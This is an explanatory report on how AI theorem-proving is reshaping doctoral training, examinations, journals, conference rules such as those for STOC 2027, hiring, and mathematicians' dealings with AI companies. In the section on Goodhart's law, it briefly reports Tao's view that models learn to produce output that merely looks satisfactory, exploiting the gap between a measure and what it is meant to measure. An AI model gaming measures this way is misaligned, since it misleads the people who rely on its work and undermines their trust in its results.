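In the early years, students learn mostly from weekly problem sets that require proofs. A student stuck on a problem for an evening tries small cases, finds out why the obvious approach fails, and notices that the proof has not yet used one of the assumptions. A model can write the whole solution in seconds. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, worries that students will "equate exposure to a solution with ownership of an idea".

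American doctoral students then take qualifying examinations in subjects such as algebra and analysis, which decide whether they can go on to research. Students can't use a model during a supervised exam, but they can use one beforehand to get proofs to memorize. Glickenstein (2026) points out in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* that written exams already reward rehearsed proofs without showing whether a student could find the flaw in a bad one. Students who have always had AI to check their homework may never have learned to find such flaws themselves.

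Next, an adviser usually suggests a research problem that extends somebody else's work. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues wrote a first paper this way, doing simple but tedious calculations that an older graduate student needed for a more general case of an earlier result. The respondent thought AI could do the calculations easily, but the project taught them a lot and gave them a mentor for the rest of the PhD. First Proof's referees found in June that AI systems are especially good at such extensions. Klainerman considers this more serious than the problem with homework, which oral exams can partly solve, because a doctoral student can now get results without becoming independent.

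The last stage is the thesis, a document of original results that the student defends before a committee. According to Koberda's *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), a strong thesis used to show that its author had technical skill, persistence, knowledge of a field and some judgement. A committee can no longer infer these from the document, even if the student never used AI, because a reader has no way of knowing that.

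### Do students learn less with AI?

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), took place in a Turkish high school in 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand students to three groups. All the students had the same lessons, practised on the same problems, and then took an exam without help. One group practised with only books and notes. The second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutor built on the same model, which followed teachers' instructions to give hints rather than answers.

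During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the group without AI, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower. Many students in the chatbot group had just asked for the answers, and the group did not notice that they had learned less.

Harsh Kumar and colleagues had more encouraging results in *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), an online experiment with 1,200 participants. Those who read a model's explanation of an answer did better on later questions than those who saw only the answer. They gained most if they had first tried the problem themselves. The comparison slightly favors AI, because students learn less from a bare answer than from a teacher.

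There is much less evidence from university courses in which students write proofs. *Gen AI in Proof-Based Math Courses* (Klawa, Rajpal and Thomas, 2025, revised 2026) examines three online courses in algebra and topology at Indiana University East in spring 2025. Students could use Microsoft's Copilot for all their work, as long as they checked and justified what it produced. The researchers invited 59 students, received 19 survey responses from 17 of them, and interviewed four. In eight responses, the student had not used AI for the course. In seven, the student considered using it cheating, although the rules allowed it. Most users found Copilot more helpful for looking things up than for proving things, and one compared the experience to "debugging code".

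This was a pilot study with no comparison group, and it measured what students thought of the tool rather than what they learned. One of its findings may already be out of date. A student who called Copilot "a godsend" said its mistakes were useful because they forced people to think, but a model that gets every undergraduate proof right would no longer have this benefit.

The school results only partly apply to doctoral students. Practice scores can probably hide poor learning at any level, because a person who is given an answer doesn't practice finding it. But there is no reason to expect the same 17%. The school students were learning standard methods for an exam soon afterwards, while doctoral students are learning to make progress on problems that nobody has solved. Doctoral students have also chosen the subject and usually know enough to ask for a hint. But they are more tempted to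 ask for the full answer, since a finished result can become a paper and help them get a job.

The same experiment would be hard to run on doctoral students, so departments will have to decide using weaker evidence. Each department has only a few doctoral students, they all work on different problems, and it takes about five years to see how they turn out.

### Should students avoid AI or learn to use it?

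Tao would tightly restrict students' use of AI during training. His own struggle with Bourgain's papers suggests why, since a student who asks a model to explain each hard line never has to struggle that way.

Koberda, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, makes a more detailed version of this argument. He distinguishes two kinds of cognitive offloading, the psychologists' term for handing mental work to a machine. Offloading is productive if it removes drudgery and leaves people with the skills they need to judge the result, and premature if doing the task would have built those skills. The same task can be either, depending on who offloads it. A professor who has AI prove a routine lemma saves an afternoon, but a second-year student who does the same may never learn to prove such lemmas.

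He therefore suggests that students work in two modes. In independent mode, they work without AI whenever the aim is to develop or test a skill that AI would otherwise exercise for them. In augmented mode, they may use AI as aggressively as they like for their research. He doesn't propose a timetable, and expects mathematicians to need years of experience to find the right balance.

Others put more weight on learning to use AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of researchers in symplectic geometry tell students that "ignoring AI is not an option", whatever students think of it. They want students to practise using it efficiently and learn its limits. Junaid Mubeen, in a talk summarized in the National Academies' *Keynote 2* (2026), argued that banning AI will not work. He thinks students turn to it because most mathematics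 classes don't make them curious and grades reward correct answers.

On fairness, Moradifam argues that rich students have always been able to pay a tutor who takes the struggle out of homework. For graduate students, help used to depend on being in a strong department, and AI now gives a patient tutor to those who are not in one. But AI subscriptions cost money. Of the 181 survey respondents who reported how they paid for one, 62% paid at least partly themselves, and only 23% had access through a department or university. The geometers want institutions to cover the cost.

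The two sides agree more than they seem to. Koberda notes that it takes little expertise to get a subtly wrong argument from an AI system, but finding the mistake may take years of training. Students can learn to write prompts in a week, but they can't learn to use AI well until they know a good deal of mathematics. The two sides still disagree about how long students should wait before using it. Kumar's result suggests that for a single problem, an hour or an evening of trying it alone might be enough, but no experiment has tested how long students should wait when learning a whole skill.

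Students could also learn to use AI by watching more experienced people do it. Etingof and Gerovitch outline research labs in which a group thinks about a problem together, uses AI carefully and checks the AI's output. A student there would see a senior mathematician reject a plausible argument, and could ask why.

### Examinations

Glickenstein, who teaches at the University of Arizona, wants to keep the existing examinations but change some of the questions. He would normally ban AI from timed qualifying exams and give 20 to 30 per cent of each exam to tasks that test judgement, such as finding the error in a proof, repairing a false theorem or comparing two definitions.

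In one of his sample questions, a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, and the functions' integrals (the areas under their graphs) also converge. A student claims that the sequence must then converge uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between each function and the limit shrinks to zero. The candidate has to decide whether the student is right.

Between 0 and 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on approach 0 everywhere except at 1, where they always equal 1. The areas under them are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink to 0. But however high the power, the function is still above 1/2 at some points just below 1, so the largest gap between the function and its limit never shrinks to 0.

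The candidate must then state a similar theorem that is true. One possible answer is Dini's theorem, which guarantees uniform convergence on such an interval if continuous functions decrease towards a continuous limit. The powers of x decrease, but their limit jumps from 0 to 1 at the end of the interval, so the same example shows why the theorem requires a continuous limit. A student could memorize this case, but not every false claim an examiner might invent.

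Moradifam sees a difficulty with questions like these, because AI is also getting better at finding flaws and comparing approaches. If set as homework, they would soon test the model again rather than the student, so they work only where somebody can see who is answering. Glickenstein borrows a distinction from the education researcher Corbin and colleagues between rules that students have to choose to obey, such as a ban on AI in homework, and changes to the assessment itself, such as a supervised exam.

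In an oral exam, students have to answer on their own, even if they prepared with AI, and the examiner can follow up on any answer. Glickenstein would ask which lemma is central to a proof, what goes wrong without a particular hypothesis, and what the student would try if the approach failed.

Oral exams are practical for a doctoral programme with a dozen students a year, but examining 200 students in a lecture course for 20 minutes each would take 67 hours. Moradifam suggests that AI might eventually conduct the exams, asking follow-up questions and helping the teacher judge the answers, though he is unsure whether it would be reliable enough when the stakes are high. Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves affect how well people perform in oral exams, so he would not judge anyone's understanding on one exam alone.

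### What a thesis should show

Koberda would still expect most theses to contain a substantial new result. He also wants the student to explain where the problem and the ideas came from, including approaches that failed, and what other mathematicians should learn from the work. The thesis should describe which tasks the student gave to machines and how the student checked the results. At the defence, examiners would change a hypothesis and ask what no longer holds, or have the student reconstruct part of an argument.

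Glickenstein is more concerned with procedure. He wants the student and committee to decide early which uses of AI are acceptable, because correcting grammar carries little risk, whereas generating a proof can change the mathematics. His rule for the defence is that a thesis should contain only claims its author can defend independently. The geometers ask students to keep their prompts and the AI's answers in something like a laboratory notebook. They are stricter about writing and do not accept AI-generated text as a thesis manuscript.

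Glickenstein disclosed using a language model to help draft his paper, and Koberda disclosed using ChatGPT extensively to test his arguments. This is consistent with Koberda's theory that people who already have the skills can safely hand more of the work to AI.

Koberda also sees a danger in his own proposal. Judgement and taste are harder to measure than the number of theorems, and senior mathematicians might favour their own students if they could simply declare who has taste. He would therefore use several kinds of evidence and more than one judge.

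In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to discuss doctoral programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department, and lists Glickenstein's paper as further reading. All 24 came from research universities. Graduate students and postdocs spoke on a panel but were not among them.

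A second Harvard meeting in October dealt with research, and its conclusions are more about resources than exams. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), universities and funders must prioritize training, funding and empowering students and early-career mathematicians. The report acknowledges that its recommendations may mean more work for faculty for a time. Faculty time is also an obstacle for Glickenstein and Koberda, since longer defences and more oral exams require more of it.

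The October meeting left undergraduate teaching for a possible later summit. Others have made recommendations, though so far only general ones. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, March 2026) recommends broader curricula. TPSE Math's *A Vision for Modernizing Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which came out of a summit in May, calls for courses to change in response to AI, data and more powerful computing tools.

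### What departments have done so far

Most of the changes that universities have made are rules about AI use. Glickenstein reviewed a number of them:

| University | Work covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame (mathematics) | Comprehensive exams and theses | No AI-generated content without approval; students must disclose approved use |
| Oxford (mathematics) | Master's dissertations | AI may help with literature searches, code, grammar and ideas, but not write substantial text or interpret the mathematics |
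| Northwestern (mathematics) | Graduate courses | AI may aid understanding, but students write homework in their own words |
| Georgia | Theses | No AI unless the student's committee authorizes a specific use |
| Illinois State | Theses and comprehensive exams | Students disclose all AI use to their committee |
| Arizona State | Final projects and theses | The committee decides how much AI is acceptable, and for what |

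Georgia's rule dates from 2024, when a model could not have written a thesis in pure mathematics. Nearly all of these rules depend on students' honesty, and Glickenstein advises against relying on software that claims to detect AI-written text. He considers the thesis defence the one strong safeguard departments already have.

Faculty in the same department often disagree about what to do next. For *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians and found them split on how far AI should go in research and teaching. Brandenberger and her co-authors surveyed graduate students in their own department at MIT and sent the department an open letter about the results. One respondent to their later, wider survey wished institutes would give "guidance instead of platitudes".

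Koberda reports that Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional project begun now might prepare them for a career that will no longer exist in a recognizable form. This spares individual students that risk, but if many advisers did the same, there would soon be few young mathematicians, however capable AI turned out to be.

Some students are choosing to leave academia. One wrote anonymously in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) that they had decided to leave after the doctorate because the profession was turning into "something alien, something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or AI's ability. Alex Kontorovich reports in Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) that famous professors, among others, are telling students to drop out now. He disagrees and argues that people will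 still be paid to do mathematics. Application figures cannot yet show how many people the October release has put off, because students are only now applying for the first doctoral places to open since then.

### When a machine solves the thesis problem

A student may spend three years on a problem and then find that an AI company has published the answer. The October release contained results on 372 problems, so this could happen to anyone whose thesis depends on a well-known question. Switching to a nearby problem may not be enough. Klainerman notes that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said the release had "annihilated" his field.

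The accounts from young researchers so far are mostly anonymous and concern smaller losses. One survey respondent lost what they called a moderate result to another group that had used AI. Another belonged to a lab that had agreed to work on a problem with little AI. A visiting graduate student heard a presentation of the unfinished work, gave the problem to a model, and privately sent its proof to the head of the lab. The respondent was not surprised that AI could solve the problem, but found it unnerving that the visitor had not warned them. The geometers' recommendations would forbid submitting a colleague's unpublished results to a commercial model without consent, but an open question mentioned in a talk is harder to protect.

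The geometers advise supervisors to consider whether AI could quickly solve a problem before offering it to a student, much as they would check the literature. They also expect thesis topics to become more open-ended. This should prevent the worst cases, but a problem that is safe in a student's first year may not be safe by the third, given that models went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis between July 2025 and November 2026.

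The advice also seems to conflict with the survey respondent whose first paper came from tedious calculations, and who wants advisers to keep giving students small projects even when ChatGPT could do them. Both can be right if they apply to different stages of training. A first project can be an exercise, so it does little harm if a machine can already solve the problem. Building a whole thesis on such a problem is riskier, because the student needs something new at the end.

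Koberda's argument offers some help to a student who is already halfway through a thesis. If proving a theorem no longer shows that someone is a capable mathematician, a student's failure to prove it before a machine does is not much evidence of inability. Three years of work may have produced partial results and a good understanding of why several approaches fail. The student may also be best placed to work out what is new in the machine's proof and whether its method can prove more. A committee can examine all of this at the defence.

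Koberda still normally expects the student to make a substantial contribution, and a department would have to decide whether an independent second proof, or a good explanation of the first, is enough. The timing of the machine's proof also matters a great deal. A student with a nearly finished argument might need only a generous committee, while one with two years of partial progress may need a new problem and an extra year of funding.

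The geometers say that students must know in advance what a defence will require of them. Departments could apply the same principle here by agreeing in advance, for instance, to accept work that a student had completed before the machine's proof appeared. The dated pages of the notebook that the geometers recommend for recording AI use could then show how far the student had got.

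## How are journals, conferences and hiring committees adapting?

Journals, conferences and hiring committees designed their procedures when a good paper took months or years to produce, but some of the papers they now receive took an afternoon. A few have changed their rules, mostly as experiments that won't have results until 2027.

### Five stages and a bad measure

In his August essay, Tao divides the life of a solved problem into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then accept it, usually through refereeing and publication. Finally, the result enters the standard theory of its field, which Tao calls canonicalization. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and add the result to textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable.

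Each stage supplies the next, so speeding up one only lengthens the queue for the next. The Riemann proof was verified in about a day, but mathematicians were still working on the explanation two weeks later. Tao expects such queues at every stage as mathematics moves from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", though he notes that the literature was growing and referees were overworked long before AI.

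He also explains why counting solved problems has become misleading. Solving hard problems used to serve mathematicians' other goals too, so it worked as a measure of all of them. But under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose a department hires whoever has solved the most open problems. Ten years ago, a candidate with five solutions had almost certainly learned a great deal by finding them. Today, a candidate might need only a good AI subscription to produce five, and the hiring rule gives candidates a reason to produce more.

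Tao thinks AI is especially likely to exploit gaps between a measure and what it is supposed to measure, because models learn to produce output that looks satisfactory and AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to quote. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check whether a theorem is interesting or an explanation is good.

In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell University, describes how this feels to someone who needs a job. He used AI to solve an open problem about queues, then spent three weeks with his adviser refining the proof until its main idea was clear. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. He points out that a person who wants only to succeed under the present rules should skip those three weeks and solve another problem. Once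 some people do that, the rest have to follow or fall behind.

### A conference doubles in size

Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems, as mathematicians do, but publish many of their best results at conferences. Hundreds of papers arrive on the same day and a committee must judge them all by a fixed date, so these conferences came under pressure early. STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the field's two leading conferences.

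STOC, a theory conference, had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list posted in November contained 1,665. If every paper gets three reviews, the committee needs 4,995 reviews, up from about 2,400. That is an average of about 50 for each of its 99 members in the 13 weeks between the deadline and the decisions, or nearly four a week. Members can pass some reviews to outside experts, but other conferences also draw on them. Submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

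The committee was also worried about quality. It expected more mediocre papers from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. After what it calls intense debates, it voted for five changes:

| Rule for STOC 2027 | The committee's main reasons |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions | The committee needs time for meaningful discussion of each paper |
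| Authors' names appear on submissions | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid |
| The organizers post all submissions publicly | Authors should send complete papers rather than rushed drafts, and reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality |
| An author explains the paper in a video | Authors should understand their results and be able to present them |
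| Authors and reviewers may use language models, and should disclose how | The models can help with research and writing, and with checking proofs and earlier work |

The limit of five cannot cap total submissions because it does not limit the number of authors. It restrains the most prolific groups, but it would not affect a thousand newcomers submitting one paper each. Submissions exceeded the committee's expected range even with the limit, though they might have been higher without it.

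The committee's explanation for putting names on papers doesn't mention that reviewers may read a paper more generously when they recognize the author. Anonymity gave some protection to people from less famous places. But most reviewers could already find out who wrote a paper that was online, and STOC now requires every submission to be posted online.

The most unusual requirement is a video talk of about 20 to 30 minutes that shows the author who is speaking. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch any of the videos, because watching each one once would take at least 555 hours. If they do watch one, they may reject the paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's assurance that it is still evaluating the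 paper, not the video.

This is close to Tao's suggestion that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk before they publish. But nobody can question the speaker in a recorded talk, so the video probably works better as a deterrent than as a test. With the video, even a careless submission takes its author a day or two instead of a few minutes.

Another rule may matter more. STOC's call for papers requires authors to present their main ideas clearly in the first 10 to 12 pages, and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. This makes authors responsible again for explaining their work, which they have the most to gain from doing, and gives Harlev's three weeks some value.

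STOC had already tried moving some of the checking to authors. Before submitting to the 2026 conference, authors could ask for an AI-generated review, and STOC promised not to store their papers or use them to train a model. The 2027 committee is exploring similar tools for authors and reviewers.

FOCS, the other leading theory conference, may change too. Aaronson advertised a survey about its future on 4 December, in his introduction to a guest post by Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*. Braverman wants researchers to decide what they want to happen to mathematics, rather than ask what will happen as if they were spectators. Omer Reingold of Stanford University is more impatient. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), he accepts that the publication system has urgent problems, but compares hoping that slightly different rules will be enough to the bargaining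 stage of grief.

### Should journals accept machine proofs?

Mathematics journals have no common deadline, so their problem builds up more slowly. Harlev estimates what journals will receive from submissions to arXiv, where most mathematicians post their preprints. By August, monthly submissions in the most affected fields, combinatorics and metric geometry, had almost doubled since 2025. Submissions in algebraic geometry had grown less, but still considerably. He suspects that some of the growth is "slop", but points out that a large increase in good papers would overwhelm referees too.

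arXiv tightened one rule before any of this. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting review articles in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones, as Fortnow (2025) reported with regret. The rule covers surveys of other people's work in one subject, so it does nothing to limit new proofs in mathematics.

Evidence about the quality of AI-written papers comes mostly from public collections rather than journals' files. Tao says the Erdős problems website has received dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has offered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters admit they are not qualified to do so. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "some tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but calls them "atrociously written" and says they violate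 the community's standards of attribution. Mathematicians are in effect refereeing and rewriting these papers, which nobody submitted to a journal. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, says they have set up a shared repository where specialists can add missing citations and clarify the arguments.

Journal editors have to decide whether to accept papers with machine-generated proofs at all. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and mostly ignore how much of it AI contributed. He agrees, but notes that someone else then has to work out what the author did. Hiring, tenure and prize committees have long relied on journal publications to judge how good a mathematician is.

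Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that journals should not consider papers whose authors say that AI made major contributions, because there are not enough referees. She would send AI-generated proofs to a separate section of arXiv, which would require a Lean certificate for each proof and let people attach explanations or alternative proofs. Journals could then concentrate on excellent exposition and general ideas.

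Her rule would reduce the load only if authors told the truth, and she acknowledges that it gives them a reason to lie. Tao thinks mathematicians should avoid covert use "at all costs", which favours Baker's approach. But the separate section is a good idea even without the ban. Other people can use a machine proof with a certificate without a referee first spending a year on it, and a journal could later publish a good explanation of the proof.

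### Does anyone still need a journal?

Michael Goldman, a mathematician at the French research agency CNRS, would go further and do without journals. In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (2026), he considers five jobs that Michael Clarke, a writer on publishing, listed for them. arXiv already makes papers available and records who was first. Journals are also meant to check correctness, but Goldman says that many referees skim the introduction and write a hasty report, and that he now trusts a language model's audit more than a person's, including his own. Journals could help readers choose what to read, but he finds papers through arXiv and colleagues. The remaining job is to label papers, and so their authors, as good enough for a post or a grant.

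Journals are slow. Goldman cites median times from submission to acceptance of 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 16.4 months at *Algebra & Number Theory*. At the slower pace, a paper submitted in July 2025, when models had just solved five Olympiad problems, would be accepted around the time that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Journals are also expensive. French public research spends about €78 million a year on subscriptions in all fields. Goldman calculates that this would buy every researcher in France a basic AI subscription, with €20 million left over.

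Goldman's argument seems weakest on helping people choose what to read. He works in a country full of mathematicians, so colleagues can tell him which papers matter. Jaffe and Quinn argued against Thurston in 1994 that people far from the main centres depend on what is in print. If the number of papers doubles, those people will need more help choosing. Goldman also admits that he has no idea what should replace journals as a guide for hiring committees, and that an acceptance letter is one of the few occasions when anybody tells a mathematician that they have done well.

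Tao would keep human referees, but he can imagine journals using AI as a filter. Software might flag papers with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as it now flags plagiarism. This would save experts from reading the worst submissions. Tao does not believe that passing a filter could replace acceptance by other mathematicians, because authors and their tools can't produce that acceptance themselves.

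### What a formal proof saves a referee

If a paper has a complete Lean proof, the referee only has to check the formal statement to confirm correctness, but the rest of the report takes as long as before. The referee must still judge whether the theorem is new, whether it matters to anyone, whether the authors have credited the people whose ideas they used, and whether a reader will learn anything from the prose. Finding a missing citation may even take longer with an AI-generated paper, because the human author may not know the literature well enough to help. In Tao's terms, Lean speeds up verification, so papers wait on explanation and acceptance instead.

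This would still be a large saving for a long technical paper. The cost of producing formal proofs has also fallen so far that journals could reasonably start asking authors for them. The Leiden Declaration already asks authors to provide them "where feasible and appropriate". The October summit at Harvard recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and Harvard CMSA says that authors remain responsible for their claims even when proofs are checked formally or by AI. A strict requirement would be hard on authors who work in fields where Mathlib still lacks the basic definitions, and on those without access to the best AI systems.

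Some of the work may move to new kinds of venue. Tao lists Palomar, a registry for formalized proofs, and *Mathematical Discourse*, a peer-reviewed journal of video talks. Goldman would use arXiv for results that people have digested and a site called Hexagon for the raw material.

### Three papers and a chalk talk

Hiring committees used to learn from a publication list how much work candidates had done, how hard it was, and whether good journals had accepted it. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) finds problems with most of the alternatives to publication lists. Alphabetical author lists hid who did what even before AI. Statements about AI use might help, but candidates will word them carefully or mislead once committees judge people by them. Recommendation letters were always inflated, and many now seem to be AI-generated. Committees may also end up rewarding access to more expensive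 models.

In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), the mathematician Alice Barbora Tumpach responds to that last problem. She thinks every paper should disclose the resources behind it as well as the use of AI. She discloses that she has a temporary position, supports herself through a scholarship programme and has no professional AI account. A committee that knew this could take it into account, though the facts are personal and would be hard to check.

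Fortnow quotes a short statement by a group of theory faculty, and thinks departments could do worse than follow it. It has two recommendations:

1. A committee should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, which the candidate chooses, and any number from before then.
2. It should test how thoroughly the candidate understands these works, for example with a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or a longer and more mathematical interview.

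The first recommendation removes the reason to produce a fourth paper. Harlev could then spend his three weeks rewriting without hurting his chances, because a committee would judge the paper's quality and ignore how many others he might have written. The limit doesn't end the race to be first, so the delay could still hurt him if someone else published the result in the meantime. The second recommendation makes it risky for mathematicians to submit papers they can't explain.

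The idea of judging researchers on a few papers did not begin with AI. In Amstat News (2024), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, statisticians suggested judging faculty on a small fixed number of manuscripts. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that much of Europe already does this. German and Dutch funding agencies consider only a few publications from each applicant, and every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers. But only one or two of the jobs she has applied for asked for three, and she still meets committee members who count papers until somebody reminds them that their institution has promised not to.

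The blogger siddevic, who works on theory and machine learning, is less hopeful. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic observes that universities usually hire people with many papers rather than a few excellent ones, and that the papers researchers are proudest of are often not the ones other people value. The second observation is a fair warning to candidates, but it is a weak objection to the proposal because they can ask colleagues which three papers to send.

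The cutoff date creates an imbalance that will last for years. In 2029, one candidate might have ten papers from before July 2026 and three from after it, while another, who started research in 2027, has eight. The committee would consider all thirteen of the first candidate's papers but only three of the second's eight. The rule favors older papers because they are better evidence of what their author can do unaided. But the second candidate can't produce such evidence, however able they are, so committees will have to revise the rule before long.

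### What the Harvard summit recommended

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry attended the October summit. They concluded that departments have relied on theorems as their main measure of achievement for decades and can't continue to. In their report, they ask committees to give explicit credit for many more activities, including posing new questions, opening research directions, formalizing mathematics and maintaining shared projects. They say that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics should count as an important contribution, and that being the first to prove something should count for less, especially if AI could have proved it with little work.

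Applicants might send new kinds of material, such as explanatory videos or evidence that they have written for different audiences. For now, departments might also accept research statements that don't mention future plans. The report gives no reason for this, but a plan written this winter could be out of date by the interview, and someone else could give a promising idea from an application to a model.

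A long list makes it easy for committees to go on as before. Bessis has found that many mathematicians praise teaching and exposition but still defer to whoever proved the hardest theorem when hiring. Harlev therefore wants each department to state in its job advertisements, starting this year, which activities it values, and then to reward them. He deliberately leaves the choice of activities to the departments. They would choose differently and learn from each other, which seems quicker than waiting for the whole profession to agree. Calegari argues that mathematicians should focus on hiring and publishing because they have far more control over these than over companies worth trillions of dollars.

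### Who would pay for the new rules?

The extra work would fall first on faculty. Goldberg's department receives many hundreds of applications for each post. With 300 applicants, reading three papers from each would mean reading 900 papers, and holding an hour's chalk talk with each would take 300 hours. A committee can test understanding only after it has cut the list to perhaps ten people, and it will make that cut using publication lists and letters, which people no longer trust. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked candidates for a single paper and wasn't sure that even this was always read.

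He suggests that AI could do the first pass through applications, as it does in many companies. It would read every statement, paper and letter more thoroughly than a tired professor, which could help applicants from universities the committee knows little about. It could also interview candidates about their research. He suspects that departments would be uneasy about this, with some reason, since candidates would quickly learn to write applications for the model. Having AI suggest applicants for a person to reconsider seems safer than letting it reject anyone.

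The new tests would favour confident speakers. Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring to rest more on talks, discussion and oral examination, and Goldberg also wants more weight on lectures and interviews. Koberda warns that nerves and language affect how well people do in oral exams, and the same applies to hiring. STOC ignores the production quality of its videos, but its reviewers can still reject a paper for a poor talk. Committees could reduce the unfairness by giving more weight to answers than to delivery, sending some questions in advance, and accepting a written explanation as well. Papers also favour good writers, but AI can now hide bad writing, and it can't yet give a blackboard talk for a weak speaker.

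Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that American computer science departments with money are still hiring, while many others have cut back or stopped. It predicts that the strongest theory candidates will find good positions and that the next group will struggle more than before. In this market, small differences in how a committee reads an application will decide more careers in the second group than in the first.

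Candidates whose main result AI has also proved have the most to lose if nothing changes. The Harvard report says departments should value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. This is easy to apply to a candidate who posted a preprint in September and saw the same theorem in OpenAI's release in October, because the dates show that the candidate's proof came first. A candidate who was two months from finishing has only drafts, and a committee can't easily tell whether the candidate wrote the last part before or after reading the machine's proof. The committee can ask, as at a thesis defence, why the obvious approaches fail, which the published proof may not explain.

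## What have mathematicians asked of AI companies, and with what result?

Only an AI company can decide which open problems its unreleased models will attempt and when to publish the answers. Since June 2026, mathematicians have tried to influence those decisions. One group wrote a declaration after months of consultation, and 25 Fields medallists published a protest within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement. Nine mathematicians agreed to advise OpenAI, while the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

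### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Sixteen authors then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June after asking other mathematicians to comment on a draft. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed the declaration.

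Eleven of its 23 recommendations are for individual mathematicians, eight are for mathematical organizations and funders, and four are for governments. Individuals should disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for the correctness of their papers and try to find the sources of an AI system's ideas. Organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and prepare to get involved when somebody claims a major result by unconventional means. Governments should regulate AI companies, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

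None of the 23 recommendations is addressed to AI companies. The authors explain that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. They do ask mathematicians who collaborate with industry to keep to the profession's usual standards, and they want employees to be free to speak openly about company policy.

Companies are interested in mathematics partly because a proof assistant can check a formal proof without a person, so they can generate problems and train a model on the results almost without limit. They hope the skill will carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Solved problems are also good advertising. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the authors, described "a competition to the death" in which the main labs use mathematics to attract investment, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't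 believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). If he is right, a company that agreed to leave famous problems alone would be giving up publicity it thinks it needs to survive.

The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487 signatories, but there is little evidence that the declaration affected the companies that summer. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that when OpenAI announced its ten Astra results in August, it added a statement on "responsibility to the mathematical community" that acknowledged concerns about attribution and accountability. That same month, Stephen Miller complained that one of the ten results relied on his work.

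### Twenty-five Fields medallists

The medallists' statement appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won his medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won his in July. Tao (2026) regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they had not had time to consult people as the Leiden group had.

The medallists argue that the companies' goals and the mathematical community's goals are "severely misaligned". Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put in textbooks. Companies treat the solution itself as the goal and use it as a benchmark. They often rush to announce it before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the old ones. The medallists add that AI-conceived ideas "would never become fully alive" without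 mathematicians willing to develop them.

The statement's signatories make no specific demand, saying only that companies, mathematicians and society must address these issues urgently and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. Even so, the statement had a more direct result than the 23 recommendations from Leiden. Over 7,000 people signed it within a week, and OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. This was probably due more to who signed the statement and when it appeared than to its wording.

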